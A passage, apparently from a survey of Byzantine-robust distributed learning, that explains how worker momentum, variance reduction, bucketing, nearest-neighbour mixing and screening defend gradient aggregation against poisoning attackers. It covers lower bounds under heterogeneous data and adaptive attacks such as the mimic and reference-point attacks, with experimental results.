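The rule's error must thus be at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two vectors in the group, whichever $n-f$ workers are honest. This is a property of the rule alone, so it requires no assumption about the noise. The trimmed mean, both medians, a variant of Krum and minimum diameter averaging all satisfy it whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. In minimum diameter averaging, the server averages the group of $n-f$ vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest.

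For any such rule with worker momentum, they prove that training reaches a point where the expected squared gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{n-f}+\lambda^2(n-f)\Big)}.$$

Krum's old condition on the variance-to-norm ratio disappears, and the server can make the bound as small as it likes by training for longer.

The proof tracks drift, which is the distance of the honest workers' momenta from their mean, and deviation, which is the distance of that mean from the current true gradient. Raising $\beta$ reduces drift and increases deviation. The loss may not fall steadily, so Farhadkhani and colleagues track a weighted sum of the loss and the squared deviation, and choose $\beta$ so that the sum falls.

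The bound is too loose to guide the choice of a rule. For 51 workers, 12 attackers and a large model, the term $\lambda^2(n-f)$ is about 15 for minimum diameter averaging, 189 for Krum, 576 for the trimmed mean and 2,600 for the coordinate-wise median. Without attackers, only the other term remains, and it is 0.026. Taken literally, the bound implies that training with Krum would need several thousand times as many rounds as training without attackers. Its ranking of the rules is also doubtful, since the bounds that Bareilles and colleagues published in 2026 rank the trimmed mean above Krum.

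### How the rules performed with momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues also ran their 25-worker CIFAR-10 test with momentum. Besides *A Little Is Enough*, they tried reversed gradients from 11 attackers, and flipped labels and flipped gradient bits from five attackers. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate for every rule, with the largest gains against *A Little Is Enough* and reversed gradients. Centred clipping was best in almost all tests, and under those two attacks its results were very close to those of training without attackers.

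They also varied the radius from 0.1 to 1,000, without momentum, and found that the final accuracy hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the rule is easy to tune. But a radius of 1,000 is probably larger than any difference between the vectors in that experiment, so centred clipping would clip nothing and reduce to plain averaging. The stable results may therefore mean that these attacks did little harm even to a plain average.

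Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 1,512 settings, with $\beta$ from 0 to 0.999. With five attackers among 25 workers on CIFAR-10, or among 15 on MNIST, every resilient rule they tested came close to the accuracy of training without attackers at $\beta = 0.99$. Without momentum, *A Little Is Enough* did clear damage to the same rules. On CIFAR-10, momentum did not help a method that simply drops the longest vectors, which did equally badly at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.99$. This is unsurprising, since a biased vector need not be long.

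In these tests, setting $\beta$ to 0.99 protected centred clipping against *A Little Is Enough* but made it much worse against flipped labels, while $\beta = 0.9$ could work well. Karimireddy and colleagues' favourable results therefore depend on settings that a server would have to find without knowing the attack. A later section describes an attack aimed at centred clipping.

### Variance reduction

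Momentum averages noise away over time. Variance reduction removes it by comparing gradients of the same examples at different models. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, combine the geometric median with SAGA, an existing method of this kind. Each worker keeps a table with the most recent gradient of every one of its $J$ examples. In each round it picks an example $j$ at random and sends

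$$\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f_j(\phi_j) + \frac1J\sum_{k=1}^{J}\nabla f_k(\phi_k),$$

where $\phi_k$ is the model at which it last computed the gradient of example $k$. It then updates the table.

Suppose the gradient of example $j$ is $0.2x + e_j$, where $e_j$ is its fixed offset from the average. The offset cancels between the first two terms, leaving $0.2(x-\phi_j)$ plus the average of the table. As the model converges, $\phi_j$ approaches $x$ and every honest worker sends nearly its full gradient.

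Wu and colleagues analyse the method for strongly convex losses. With ordinary gradients, the final squared distance from the minimum is of order $(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)/\mu^2$, multiplied by a factor that grows with the Byzantine fraction. SAGA removes the sampling noise, which reduces the order to $\zeta^2/\mu^2$ and leaves only the error from differences between the workers' data. The theorem guarantees only very slow convergence, because the step size it permits shrinks with $J^2$. With 1,000 examples per worker, as in one of their tests, it guarantees much progress only after tens of millions of rounds, but a step size of 0.02 worked well in that test.

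In the same test, on a small classification task, the variance of honest messages was about 0.1 with single examples, 0.01 with batches of 50 and 0.001 with SAGA. Another experiment in the paper used a small neural network trained on MNIST, with 50 honest workers and 20 attackers. The table gives the network's accuracy with the geometric median.

| Attack | Single examples | Batches of 50 | SAGA |
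|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Reversed gradient times 3 | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| All messages sum to zero | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

SAGA did about as well as batches of 50 with far less computation per round, but it needs much more memory. For 1,000 examples and a million four-byte parameters, its table of gradients takes 4 gigabytes on every worker, a thousand times as much as momentum.

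Momentum-based variance reduction needs no table. The worker computes the gradient of its current batch twice, at the new model and at the previous one, and uses the difference to bring its old momentum up to date:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t(x_t) + \beta\,\big(m_{t-1} + g_t(x_t) - g_t(x_{t-1})\big),$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the gradient of round $t$'s batch at model $x$. In the ten-worker example, every batch has the same curvature, so the difference is exactly the change in the true gradient. The staleness disappears entirely, and the worker can use a higher $\beta$ without falling behind.

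Karimireddy and colleagues combine this with a robust rule and obtain an average squared gradient that falls as $T^{-2/3}$, instead of $T^{-1/2}$ with ordinary momentum. Reducing the gradient's norm tenfold then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000. Each round requires two gradients, but this extra computation is small compared with the savings if the theory holds. The theory requires the gradient of each batch to change smoothly with the model, a stronger condition than smoothness of the average loss.

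### Momentum with compressed messages

A worker on a slow connection may not be able to send a full vector every round. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 method, let it send only the largest entries, a tenth of them in some tests. Each worker averages its gradients twice,

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t, \qquad u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,v_t,$$

and the server keeps a copy of what it has received from that worker so far. The worker sends the largest entries of the difference between $u_t$ and the copy, and both sides add them to the copy. The server then applies its robust rule to the copies. Whatever the worker leaves out of one message remains in the difference and can go out later.

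Li and colleagues prove that double momentum has about half the variance of single momentum when $\beta$ is close to 1. At $\beta = 0.9$, the variance factor is about $1/38$ for double momentum and $1/19$ for single. But the gradients in $u_t$ are also twice as old on average, and single momentum with the same average age ($\beta = 0.947$) has a factor of $1/37$, so the halving isn't an advantage in itself. Double momentum helps with compression because $u_t$ changes more smoothly from round to round, so the worker has less to send and the copy stays closer to the true value. In the error bound, the term that links noise to compression shrinks with $(1-\beta)^4$, compared with $(1-\beta)^2$ for an earlier method with single momentum.

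The method needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds to reach a gradient of length $\varepsilon$, and a version with momentum-based variance reduction needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Both results assume that the workers' data are similar enough for the remaining error, of order $\zeta^2$, to lie below the target. In tests with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, both versions reached a low loss faster than the earlier methods under four attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*. The server keeps a copy for each worker, so it again stores $n$ vectors and loses part of the memory saving from worker momentum.

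### Adding differential privacy

Differential privacy requires random noise. If each worker added its own noise before sending, the honest vectors would lie farther apart and attackers would have more room to hide among them. In DP-BREM, Gu and colleagues avoid this by having the workers send momentum without privacy noise. The server combines the momenta robustly and then adds noise to the result, so the noise protects the published model without widening the spread of the honest vectors.

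Momentum complicates the privacy calculation because a gradient from one round still affects the updates in later rounds. Gu and colleagues therefore calculate the privacy loss from the momentum, whereas the usual method uses each gradient.

The basic version also requires the workers to trust the server, which receives their individual vectors. A second version, DP-BREM+, removes this requirement through secure aggregation. The workers generate the noise jointly, and Gu and colleagues show that this preserves the privacy and robustness properties. The design is for cross-silo training, where the participants are a modest number of organisations such as hospitals.

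Privacy still reduces accuracy. The noise is added after the workers have done their averaging, so momentum does not reduce it. Each additional round also reveals a little more, so a longer run needs more noise per round for the same protection. Gu and colleagues tested several privacy budgets and attacks, and report that DP-BREM balances privacy and accuracy better than several competing private methods and is more resistant to attackers. The accuracy lost to privacy is a separate measure, the gap between DP-BREM and the same training without noise, and it depends on how strict a privacy budget the participants choose.

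## When honest workers hold different data

Windows and momentum average out sampling noise, but they do not remove differences between workers' data. If one hospital treats mostly elderly patients, its gradients will differ from those of the other hospitals in the same way every round. An attacker's bias can also stay the same from round to round.

### The spread that averaging leaves

Suppose each honest worker's gradient differs from the honest mean by a roughly constant offset, on top of its sampling error. Averaging over $K$ rounds reduces the error as before but leaves the offset, so the expected squared distance of an honest average from the honest mean is

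$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2.$$

If $\zeta^2 = \sigma^2/4$, the two parts are equal after only four rounds, and the second part does not shrink however long the window.

In the Krum example with 51 workers and 12 attackers, this larger spread gives the attackers lasting cover. If the honest offsets point in unrelated directions, as the errors do, the same comparison of scores shows that Krum selects an attacker while

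$$z < 1.36\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\zeta^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

| Window $K$ | Limit on $z$, same data | Limit on $z$, $\zeta^2 = \sigma^2/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Endless | 0 | 0.68 |

Worker momentum is subject to the same floor, with a limit of 0.75 at $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $\beta = 0.99$. Variance reduction removes more of the sampling noise, but Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Distributed Learning* that it also helps little when workers' data differ.

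### Honest workers who look like attackers

A long memory can also make the server mistake honest workers for attackers. In the ten-worker example, suppose one honest worker holds data on which the gradient is always 2 lower than on the other honest workers' data. This difference would not stand out in a single round, because $\sigma$ is also 2. But after 100 rounds the typical error of a worker's average is only 0.2, so this worker's average lies ten times that far below the others.

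The two attackers who send the honest mean minus 2 leave almost the same record as this honest worker. A server that expels workers at four times the typical error would catch those attackers after about 16 rounds and would expel this worker at about the same time. More rounds make this mistake more certain. The expulsion does harm because it moves the point where the honest workers' joint loss is lowest from 1.25 to 0.

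In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues describe the server's dilemma. An update that looks "weird" may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from specialised data, which the model needs.

### An error that no defence can avoid

They turn this dilemma into a lower bound with another pair of worlds. Both have 51 workers, $\zeta = 1$, $\mu = 0.2$ and no sampling noise. In the first world everyone is honest, but 12 workers hold unusual data with the gradient $0.2x - 2.06$, while the other 39 have $0.2x$. The mean gradient is about $0.2x - 0.49$, so the minimum is at about 2.4. In the second world the same 12 workers are attackers who pretend to hold unusual data, and the minimum is at 0.

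Counting by worker separated the two worlds in the earlier proof about permutation-invariant methods. It is no use here, because the same 12 workers send the same low values in both worlds, round after round. A server that compromises at 1.2 has an excess loss of about 0.15 in each. In general, every method has a problem on which

$$f(\hat x) - f(x^\star) \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{8\mu} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4},$$

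depending on which measure of error one prefers. (The published proof has $4\mu$ in place of $8\mu$, which is twice what its construction gives.) More rounds, larger batches and better record-keeping all leave this limit where it is.

Allouah and colleagues sharpen the result and question its main assumption. A fixed bound $\zeta^2$ fails even for simple regression problems. If one worker's gradient is $x$ and another's is always 0, the two differ without limit as $x$ grows. They therefore let the differences grow with the gradient:

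$$\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2 \le \zeta^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

Under this condition, no method can guarantee any finite error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and below that threshold the excess loss can still be as large as

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot\zeta^2.$$

For 12 attackers among 51 workers, with the same $\zeta$ and $\mu$ as above, this is 0.28 for $B=0$ and 0.5 for $B=1$. At $B=1.5$ the threshold is exactly 12/51, so no guarantee holds even though fewer than a quarter of the workers are attackers.

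The proof divides the workers into three groups. Two groups of $f$ workers each have equally curved losses with minima at different points, and the remaining $n-2f$ workers have flatter losses. Either curved group could be the attackers. The flatter losses have little effect on the location of the true minimum, so it depends heavily on which curved group is honest. The larger $B$ is, the flatter the remaining losses can be and the farther apart the two possible true minima, and at the threshold the distance between them has no limit.

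It is harder to say how large $B$ is in practice. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is always enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 10, then $B^2 = 19$, which would rule out guarantees once one worker in 21 is Byzantine. But the formula can give a larger $B$ than needed. When all workers' losses have the same constant curvature, it gives $B^2 = 1$, although $B = 0$ would be enough.

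### Copying an honest worker

In the mimic attack, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, every attacker copies the gradients of the same honest worker. The server receives only genuine gradients, but that worker's data is heavily over-represented.

If 12 attackers among 51 workers all copy one honest worker, that worker's vector makes up 13/51 (about 25%) of a plain average, instead of the 1/39 it would have among honest workers alone. Krum does much worse. The copied vector has 12 neighbours at distance zero and 25 at the usual distance between honest workers, so its score is about two thirds of any other worker's. Krum therefore selects it every round, and the model trains on one worker's data. Averaging over rounds scales all the nonzero distances by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

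Copying an honest worker's gradient does little harm when all workers draw on the same data, because the copied gradient is noisy but correct on average. The attackers therefore look for a worker with unusual data. They watch the vectors that honest workers send for about one pass over the data, find the direction in which those vectors vary most, and copy the worker farthest along that direction.

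Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with five attackers among 25 workers. In the version where honest workers held different data, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so each honest worker had images of only one or two digits.

| Rule | Accuracy, same data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
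| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Attackers who copy an honest worker have been described as impossible to filter out because each one looks exactly like a real worker. But a server could notice exact duplicates, since honest workers with random batches almost never send identical vectors. The attackers could then avoid detection by adding a little noise to their copies.

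### Averaging in random groups

Their remedy, bucketing, averages workers' vectors before the server applies its usual rule. In each round the server shuffles the vectors, divides them into groups of $s$, and replaces each group with its mean. The squared distances between the means of groups without attackers are smaller, by a factor of $s$, than those between individual honest workers' vectors. Every worker's data also contribute to some group's mean, so Krum no longer has to rely on a single worker's vector.

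The drawback of grouping is that one attacker can spoil a whole group. With $s=2$, the 51 workers form 26 groups, and the 12 attackers spoil about 11 of them on average and 12 at worst, so the Byzantine fraction rises from 24% to as much as 46%. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their bounds for a Byzantine fraction after grouping of less than 1/2 for the two medians and less than 1/4 for Krum. In this example, the medians can use groups of two, though 46% is close to their limit. For Krum, the theory allows only groups of one, which have no effect. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that a rule that can withstand half the workers being Byzantine may withstand only a quarter after bucketing with $s=2$.

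Against the mimic attack, bucketing in groups of two raised accuracy from 37% to 53% for Krum, from 64% to 79% for the median, and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median. In tests with small biases and reversed gradients on the same sorted data, worker momentum alone was not enough, but combining it with bucketing improved most rules.

### Averaging with the nearest neighbours

Random groups mix attackers' vectors with honest ones. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes grouping vectors by distance instead. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies a rule such as Krum or the median to the results. The computation grows with $n^2$, as it does for Krum.

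The Krum example shows why this works. With an endless window and $\zeta^2=\sigma^2/4$, honest averages lie $0.5\sigma$ from their mean. If the attackers' bias is larger than that, every honest worker's 39 nearest vectors are the 39 honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest vector with the exact honest mean. If the bias is smaller, the 12 attackers' vectors are among the nearest 39, and each mixed vector contains 12/39 of their bias. The largest bias they can cause is therefore about $0.15\sigma$, compared with $0.68\sigma$ without mixing.

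The general guarantee uses the robustness coefficient $R$, the worst squared error of a rule relative to the honest spread. Mixing changes it to at most

$$R' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(R+1).$$

When the Byzantine fraction is small, this bound is of order $f/n$, which matches the lower bound on the error up to a constant. It holds for every set of vectors, whereas bucketing reaches the same order only on average over its random shuffles.

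But the constant in the formula can make the limit with mixing higher than the limit without it. For 12 attackers among 51 workers, Allouah and colleagues give Krum alone an upper limit of 8.67, slightly looser than the 2026 limit of 8.42. With mixing, the formula raises the 8.67 to 24, so it doesn't prove that mixing helps here. Wang and colleagues show that the bound improves only when $\delta < R/(8+9R)$, which is always less than 1/9. They conclude that mixing helps against small fractions of attackers, but the condition describes only what can be proved from this bound.

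Experiments show large gains at fractions well above that one. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them attackers. The workers held very different mixtures of digits and sent momentum with $\beta=0.9$. The table gives each rule's worst result over five attacks, including the mimic attack and *A Little Is Enough*. Accuracy without attackers was 98.03%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
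|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

These are the highest accuracies during training, so the final ones may be lower. Mixing was not always best. Under *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing. Against three of the other attacks, it did better with bucketing than with mixing. But each alternative did badly against at least one attack, and the attacker decides which attack the server faces.

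The theory does not explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean so much. The trimmed mean's coefficient is already of the best possible order without mixing, yet mixing raised its worst accuracy from 27% to 79%. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, would explain the improvement.

### Screening the momentum

Both kinds of mixing limit the mean squared difference between honest workers. A stronger assumption, that no honest worker's gradient is ever farther than $\zeta_{\max}$ from the mean, allows a smaller error. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, use this assumption in a method called Momentum Screening. Workers send momentum vectors, and the server keeps a vector if at least half of all the vectors lie within a distance $\tau$ of it, then averages the vectors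 it kept.

If $\tau$ is at least the largest distance between two honest vectors, every honest worker passes. An attacker who passes has at least one honest vector within $\tau$, so it is within $2\tau$ of the honest mean. A fraction $\delta$ of attackers can therefore move the average by at most $2\delta\tau$. Once momentum has removed most of the noise, $\tau$ is proportional to $\zeta_{\max}$, and training ends with a squared gradient of order

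$$\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2.$$

Murata and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The result doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound of order $\delta\zeta^2$. The proof of that bound relies on a few workers with very unusual data, and the smaller $\delta$ is, the more unusual their data has to be.

Screening has the better bound, constants aside, when $\zeta_{\max}/\zeta$ is below $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. This threshold is about 2 when 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine and 4.5 when 5% are. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a more realistic federated dataset, the measured ratio was roughly 1 to 3. It would be much larger if 19 of 20 workers held a random sample of all classes and the other held only one class. The server would then have to reject that worker or set a large $\tau$, which gives attackers more room to deviate. Rejection lasts only for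 the round, unlike expulsion in SafeguardSGD, but a worker whose data never change will probably be rejected again in the next.

In tests with three attackers among 20 workers, half of each honest worker's images were allocated at random and half by class. For VGG11, a large network, on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy across five attacks was 82.8% with screening, 40.6% with Krum and bucketing, and 22.7% with centred clipping. The set-up suited screening, because no worker's data were far more unusual than the rest, and Murata and colleagues chose the final $\tau$ separately for each network and dataset.

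Screening also doesn't require the server to know $f$. Most other rules need an estimate $\hat f$, and Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, calculate what a wrong one costs. An estimate that is too low can lead to an unlimited error. If it is too high, the robustness coefficient of any rule designed for $\hat f$ attackers is at least

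$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of this. For 51 workers and 12 attackers, the coefficient is at least 0.44 with the correct estimate and 1.79 if the server assumes 25. When all workers draw on the same data, long averages shrink the spread that this coefficient multiplies, so an overestimate matters less and less. With different data the spread never falls below $\zeta^2$, and the cost of caution remains.

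### Clipping distant vectors or dropping them

Centred clipping did well against the mimic attack and badly in the screening tests. Wang and colleagues identify one weakness. Clipping shortens a distant vector but still counts it, so attackers who all send distant vectors in the same direction pull the result that way, even if the server starts from the true honest mean. When the server uses the radius that their theory recommends, the squared error settles at

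$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

times the honest spread. Averaging over rounds cannot remove the part of this that comes from $\zeta^2$.

They propose to ignore any vector beyond the radius instead of shortening it, so very distant attackers have no effect. In their experiments on three image datasets, this outperformed competing rules in most cases. The gain may be smaller against attackers who know the radius, because vectors just inside it count in full and can push the result as far as clipped ones could. For 12 attackers among 51 workers, the expression above equals 0.44, and no rule can have a robustness coefficient lower than that.

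### Learning how much weight each worker deserves

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object to a habit that most of these defences share. Having removed the suspects, the server gives all remaining workers equal weight, although some classes may now be rare among them. In their method the server learns the weights $w_i$ along with the model by minimising

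$$\sum_i w_i f_i(x),$$

with a cap on each weight and a limit on how many workers can have any weight at all. It first makes a trial update. The workers then report their losses and gradients at the trial model, and the server adjusts the weights before making the real update. Each step therefore takes two rounds of communication, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster progress makes up for much of this. They also report higher accuracy than existing defences, particularly with very different data and many attackers.

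The objective conflicts with its purpose because minimising the weighted loss favours workers whose loss is low. The method therefore tends to give less weight to an honest worker with rare or difficult examples when the model may need that worker most. It also depends on workers reporting their losses truthfully, as does the defence that tracks each worker's loss.

### How the differences change during training

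The constant $\zeta^2$ is a simplification, because differences between gradients can shrink as the model improves. Suppose half the honest workers have the gradient $0.1x$ and half have $0.3x$. At $x=5$ they send 0.5 and 1.5, but at the minimum they all send 0. Here $\zeta=0$ and $B=0.5$, and attackers have smaller differences to hide in as training proceeds. Something similar can happen in a neural network large enough to fit every worker's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach a point where the gradient vanishes despite attackers, and they measured a smaller $B$ in wider networks. Their proof requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is the constant in the rule's error bound. For $c=1$ and 12 attackers among 51 workers, $B^2$ must be below 0.07, which is much stricter than the 2.25 at which guarantees become impossible.

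If the workers' losses instead have the same curvature but different minima, the differences between their gradients persist. For example, the gradients $0.2(x+5)$ and $0.2(x-5)$ differ by 2 at every $x$.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, follow these differences through a whole training run. In their model, each honest worker's data come from its own true parameters plus random noise, and workers draw fresh examples every round. They divide the average squared difference between gradients into three parts:

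- Differences between the workers' true parameters, which remain throughout.
- Noise in the examples, which shrinks in proportion to the batch size.
- An effect of starting far from the solution, which shrinks with both the batch size and the length of the run.

The last part plays the role of $B^2$, so the server can make it small by asking for larger batches. Earlier guarantees required $R B^2 < 1$, which means $B^2$ must be below 0.12 if $R$ is at Krum's upper limit of 8.67. Toso and colleagues drop this condition for any fixed $R$, provided that each worker has enough examples per round. A larger $R$ requires more examples. With large batches, the remaining error is about $R$ times the differences between true parameters, and these differences, which hide a steady bias, don't shrink as batches grow.

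This doesn't contradict the threshold of $1/(2+B^2)$. For linear regression, Toso and colleagues assume that every worker's inputs have the same covariance, so all the workers' losses have the same curvature. The proof of the threshold, however, depends on workers whose losses have different curvatures. The requirement for fresh examples every round is also hard to meet for a hospital that trains repeatedly on the same patient records.

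## Attackers who adapt to the averaging, and workers who come and go

Even when all workers draw on the same data, attackers who know that the server averages over rounds can shrink their bias to fit the narrower spread, attack in short bursts, or exploit the point from which the server measures distances. The convergence theorem for worker momentum covers much of this, because Karimireddy and colleagues let Byzantine workers send any vectors in any round. But the theorem assumes that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout and that every worker takes part in every round.

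### Smaller biases

Attackers can still pass as honest by keeping their bias below the limit of order $1/\sqrt{K}$. The theorem covers such biases, so these attackers can slow training but not stop it, provided the server raises $\beta$ for longer runs.

Attackers could instead reverse a large bias every round, so that it cancels in their averages. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tried this with *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean. Training converged normally, because the bias cancelled in the model too. In the usual form of the attack, the bias hardly changes direction. Its cosine similarity from one round to the next (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 at $\beta = 0.9$. The attack therefore depends on a steady bias, which averaging exposes. A bias whose sign depends on the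 model's position is an exception, and ByzantineSGD has an extra check to catch it.

### Short bursts

Bursts are most dangerous when the server gives more trust to workers that have behaved well, because attackers can behave well until they are trusted and then attack. Worker momentum doesn't rely on such trust. The server applies the same robust rule to every worker's latest vector, so a burst can do no more harm per round than any other attack. After a burst, honest workers compute their next gradients at the displaced model, and training can recover if enough rounds remain.

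The theorem covers bursts, but it limits only the average of the squared gradient over all rounds, so the gradient can still be large in the last few. If the squared gradient is 1 for 2,970 rounds and a burst raises it to 10 for the final 30, the average is still only 1.09. The guarantee is therefore more useful for a server that returns the model from a randomly chosen round than for one that always returns the last.

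### Attacks aimed at the reference point

Centred clipping limits how far any vector can pull the new update away from the previous one. Attackers can work out the previous update. Özfatura and colleagues showed that attackers who position their vectors relative to that update, instead of the honest mean, can escape clipping and still do harm that builds up over rounds.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. The workers all drew on the same data, and the honest ones sent momentum. The table compares final accuracy, averaged over five runs, under *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE) and the new attack.

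| Rule | ALIE, $\beta=0$ | ALIE, $\beta=0.9$ | ALIE, $\beta=0.99$ | New, $\beta=0$ | New, $\beta=0.9$ | New, $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, radius 0.1 | 40.7% | 72.2% | 80.1% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 64.8% |
| Centred clipping, radius 1 | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |

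Momentum still helps against the new attack, but much less. With a clipping radius of 1, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.99 added 48 percentage points to accuracy under *A Little Is Enough* and 26 under the new attack. The geometric median and the trimmed mean have no reference point to exploit, yet at $\beta = 0.99$ they also did much worse under the new attack. When workers held different data, centred clipping with a radius of 1 and $\beta = 0.99$ reached 26% accuracy under the new attack, compared with 61% under *A Little Is Enough*.

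The attackers do not need to see the honest workers' vectors. A version that used only the server's own updates was also effective.

These results are consistent with the convergence theorem. Its guarantee for centred clipping only covers Byzantine fractions up to 10%, and these tests exceeded that limit, though half as many attackers would not. A related test stayed within the limit, with only two attackers (8%) and $\beta = 0.9$, and accuracy was 80% under the new attack and 87% under *A Little Is Enough*. This is also consistent with the theorem, because its large constants allow errors of this size and the tests did not adjust $\beta$ and the step size as it requires.

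Özfatura and colleagues also dispute Karimireddy and colleagues' view that the clipping radius hardly matters. With a radius of 0.1, high momentum and different data, centred clipping failed to train a model even without attackers, probably because it shortened the honest updates too much.

Their remedy is to make the reference point harder to predict. The server divides the workers into partly random groups, clips the average of one group at a time, and moves the reference point after each. With $\beta = 0.9$, accuracy under the attacks they tested came close to the level without attackers. A variant that clips twice fully restored accuracy under the new attack, but was no better than ordinary centred clipping against the others. The defence weakens when several attackers are in the same group. It was also tested against an attack built for the fixed reference point, so it could do worse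 against attackers who expect the point to move.

### Why the attackers' identities must stay fixed

The proof of the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods compared two worlds, one attacked and one all-honest, that a server could tell apart only by counting each worker's low values. In the attacked world, the same 12 workers sent all the low values. If a different 12 workers can be Byzantine in each round, the attackers can spread the low values over all 51 workers, as chance does in the all-honest world. Each worker's record then looks the same in both worlds, so Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory.

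False identities cause similar trouble. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several workers, which raises the Byzantine fraction. An attacker can also leave and rejoin under a new name, which clears its record. The usual defence is to register all participants in advance, perhaps with proof of identity. That is practical for a few hospitals but harder for a run that anyone on the internet can join. Registration also does not stop a machine from switching between honest and Byzantine behaviour. Dorfman and colleagues give the example of a software update that opens a security hole in an honest worker or closes one in a Byzantine worker.

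SafeguardSGD with periodic resets tolerates some changes in which workers are Byzantine. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that honest and Byzantine workers may swap identities every six passes over the data, when the server resets its records. However, attackers have no reason to switch only at those times.

### Tolerating changes with DynaBRO

After a Byzantine worker turns honest, its momentum still contains the earlier false gradients. Dorfman and colleagues show that attackers who control different workers in turn can bias every worker's momentum at once, and that switching workers in about $\sqrt{T}$ of a run's $T$ rounds is enough to do this.

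Their method, DynaBRO, avoids long histories. Workers compute several gradients at the current model, and the server combines them with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo. Let $\hat g^{(j)}$ be the output of a robust rule when every worker sends the average of $2^j$ gradients. In each round the server draws a random whole number $J \ge 1$, with probability $2^{-J}$, and updates the model with

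$$\hat g^{(0)} + 2^J\big(\hat g^{(J)} - \hat g^{(J-1)}\big).$$

If $2^J$ exceeds $T$, it uses $\hat g^{(0)}$ alone. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability $2^{-J}$, so the expected update is

$$\hat g^{(0)} + \big(\hat g^{(1)}-\hat g^{(0)}\big) + \big(\hat g^{(2)}-\hat g^{(1)}\big) + \dots,$$

which adds up to the robust output for the largest batch allowed. Attackers have very little room to bias such a large batch. For $T = 3{,}000$ that batch has 2,048 gradients, but each worker computes only about 11 per round on average, because large values of $J$ are rare. Over the whole run that makes about 33,000 gradients, compared with the nine million that a server without memory would need if it relied on large batches alone. The price is a noisier update, since $2^J$ magnifies the occasional large correction.

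If workers change sides only between rounds, DynaBRO's guarantee is unaffected, even if they change every round. This does not contradict the lower bound, because each worker's label still links the many gradients it computes within a round. A worker that changes sides partway through a round spoils its averages, so the server checks whether $\hat g^{(J)}$ and $\hat g^{(J-1)}$ are farther apart than honest noise could explain, and uses $\hat g^{(0)}$ instead if they are.

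Let $D$ be the number of rounds in which identities change partway through, and $M$ the strict limit on the length of an honest error. With a good aggregation rule, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the average squared gradient is at most about

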